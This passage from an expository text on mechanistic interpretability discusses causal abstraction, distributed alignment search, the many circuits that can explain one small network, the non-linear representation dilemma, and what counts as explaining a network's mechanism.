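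Real networks rarely keep a variable in one neuron. Researchers therefore look for an invertible map φ that rewrites the activations h in new coordinates, one or more of which hold the variable:

h_new = φ⁻¹(φ(h_base), with the variable's coordinates taken from φ(h_source))

*Distributed alignment search* trains φ until the swaps give the outputs that the algorithm predicts. In its original form, φ can only rotate the activations. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a small network that had learned to judge whether two pairs of objects show the same relation, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or in neither. The expected algorithm checks whether each pair matches and then compares the two results. No set of neurons held these intermediate results, but a rotation revealed them.

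### Many explanations for one network

More than one explanation can pass these tests. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR. The network was small enough for them to search exhaustively for circuits, which are subsets of its neurons and connections.

Researchers found 85 circuits in a network that each computed XOR perfectly on their own. They then assigned logic gates to the neurons in each circuit and found an average of 536 assignments per circuit that were consistent with the activations, or 45,543 in total. They also started from two candidate algorithms, searched the network for places that could hold the intermediate variables, and found 159 mappings with perfect interchange intervention accuracy. Both algorithms had such mappings, so the interchange interventions could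 not show which one the network used.

Méloux and colleagues found more explanations in larger networks. When they widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number rose from 38 to 910,000 in the search that started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 in the one that started from algorithms. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but neither that nor preferring the simplest explanation left only one.

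XOR has only four distinct inputs, apart from the noise added in training, so it offers few chances to tell explanations apart. The circuit search was also fairly permissive, because it never checked how the full network responds to interventions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives an example in which a stricter test helps. A system copies an input X, either 0 or 1, to two nodes, A and B, and outputs 1 if either node is 1. A circuit containing only A gives the right output, and so does an equally simple one containing only B. But if X is 1 and we set A to 0, the full system still outputs 1 because of B, while the circuit with only A outputs 0. Setting B to 0 rules out the other small circuit in the same way, so only the circuit with both nodes passes.

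The problem also occurs in language models. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found multiple circuits for the same behavior in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. Its title suggests that circuits that look different may still perform the same computation. But *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied the analysis within defensible limits and found that the resulting circuits were not functionally interchangeable. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in three model families. It found that alternative circuits were common when the model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident.

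### When the map does the work

More fundamentally, the map φ can supply the algorithm itself. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if φ may be arbitrarily complex, any algorithm for a task can be matched to almost any network that solves the task. The proof assumes, among other things, that every input produces distinct activations at each layer and that some activations lead to each possible output. The map can then work like a lookup table. It can identify the input from its activations, look up the value of the algorithm's variable, and after a swap return activations that lead to the output the algorithm predicts.

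The experiments went further than the theorem, because they included networks that could not do the task. With a flexible nonlinear map, a small network with random weights scored over 80% on the task with two pairs of objects. Pythia models with random weights scored almost 100% on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". If a trained map can make random networks pass, then passing with that map is not evidence that a network already implemented the algorithm before the map was trained. Stitching has the same weakness, since an affine map could join clustered noise to a digit classifier.

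The freedom has limits in practice. One algorithm stayed near 50% even with the nonlinear map. When Sutter and colleagues tested the Pythia maps on names that had not appeared in training, accuracy was low. Linear maps followed the development of a 410-million-parameter Pythia model much more closely than nonlinear maps did, and they approached a perfect score only once the model had learned the task.

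Many researchers therefore restrict φ to rotations or other linear maps. Geiger and colleagues defend this as a reasonable guess about how networks store information, since later layers can easily use what a linear map can read. They knew of no variable that a pretrained large language model stores nonlinearly, though small recurrent networks do sometimes store information that way. They hold that a network implements an algorithm only relative to a class of permitted maps. They accept that every network implements every algorithm if any map is permitted, but deny that every such match is a good explanation.

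They illustrate this with a circuit for the two-pair task that computes the final answer directly from all four inputs, without checking the second pair separately. A suitable map can recover the missing check from the circuit's other values, so the circuit technically implements the two-step algorithm. But under that map, setting the first check to "different" requires changing the rule another part of the circuit follows, not just a stored value. An explanation based on such a map is unlikely to help predict what the system does with new kinds of objects.

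Another response is to fix the map in advance. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) replaces some of a network's activations and matches each remaining one to itself, so a good score cannot come from a trained map. Transcoders have a similar advantage, but only at the edges of the segment they replace, where they read and write the original network's own activations.

Even linear maps can be too permissive. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, studied how Llama 3.1-8B adds two-digit numbers. If the model stores the carried 1 as a separate variable, then replacing its value for 27 + 64 with its value for 18 + 11, where nothing is carried, should change the answer from 91 to 81. A rotation could not produce this change reliably unless it was followed by a linear map on just two coordinates.

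However, those two coordinates seem to have little to do with how the model adds. When Sutter and colleagues removed both, accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. One direction in this plane separated sums that carry from sums that do not, and a perpendicular direction moved the answer up or down by ten. The map had linked the two, so a difference along the first produced a change along the second. In a control case, where the model does use whether the subject is singular or plural to choose the verb, the two directions were not perpendicular. Other components may have compensated for the removal, so the small drop in accuracy is strong evidence but not proof.

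Makelov and colleagues raised a similar worry earlier, in 2023. They argued that a swap can succeed by activating a pathway that is inactive in normal runs, and called the result an illusion. Wu and colleagues replied that the proposed test for illusions would also reject correct explanations. Their example was a network that copies its input x through three neurons with activations x, 0 and x and output weights 0, 2 and 1. Only the third neuron contributes to the output. The test removes the part of a direction that doesn't affect the output, which for this neuron removes 80% of the swap's effect, so the neuron would count as an illusion.

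### What counts as explaining the mechanism

On a practical view, a surrogate explains a segment if it predicts what happens on new inputs and under interventions. Méloux and colleagues note that having several valid explanations is not a problem on this view, as long as each is useful for prediction or control. Replacing the segment can then establish that it behaves like the surrogate over a stated range of inputs and interventions. The tests need to go beyond the data used for fitting, since even a simplified attention head can match the original almost perfectly on familiar structures and fail on new ones. The size of the segment matters less, and a wide cut is acceptable if nobody needs to predict the effect of changing something inside it.

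Other researchers require the surrogate to reproduce the original's intermediate steps. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* argues that giving the same outputs in tests doesn't make two mechanisms equally faithful, because the readable parts of a transcoder may correspond to nothing in the original. On this view, a partial replacement can support a claim about the values entering and leaving its segment, but not about the steps inside. In the example with three numbers, a cut between the two additions is needed to test whether the network computes a + b first. Even cutting at every layer doesn't guarantee that the surrogate follows the original's steps, since the cross-layer transcoder in the Boolean toy model matched both layers' outputs while skipping the step between them.

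Researchers can run the missing test on the original network, as they did when they swapped the Texas features for California ones. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* acknowledges that this test is partly independent of the surrogate, because a surrogate that misrepresented the computation would tend to predict effects that do not occur. The carried 1 in Llama shows why researchers should also remove a value and see whether the model still works. Changing a value may control the answer even if the model does not normally use that value.

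Replacing a smaller part of the network lets researchers test more steps, but only if those steps fall within the replaced parts. A cut around one attention head cannot isolate a step that several heads share. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) explains that agreement under interventions does not by itself establish where a step occurs in the network. *Constructive* abstraction, a stricter form of abstraction, also requires each variable to have its own separate part of the network.

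A network may also have no single correct decomposition, as Bushnaq and colleagues suspect. Méloux and colleagues compare this with classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations use different terms but make identical predictions. If so, a partial replacement can show that one description fits, but not that the others are wrong.

Some descriptions can still be false under this view. Network 2 does not compute a + b in its hidden neuron, even if many other descriptions of it are accurate. The example with two copied nodes also shows that several explanations may survive only because the tests were weak. Researchers can therefore move the cut, repeat the interventions, and put the most trust in claims shared by all the surviving explanations.
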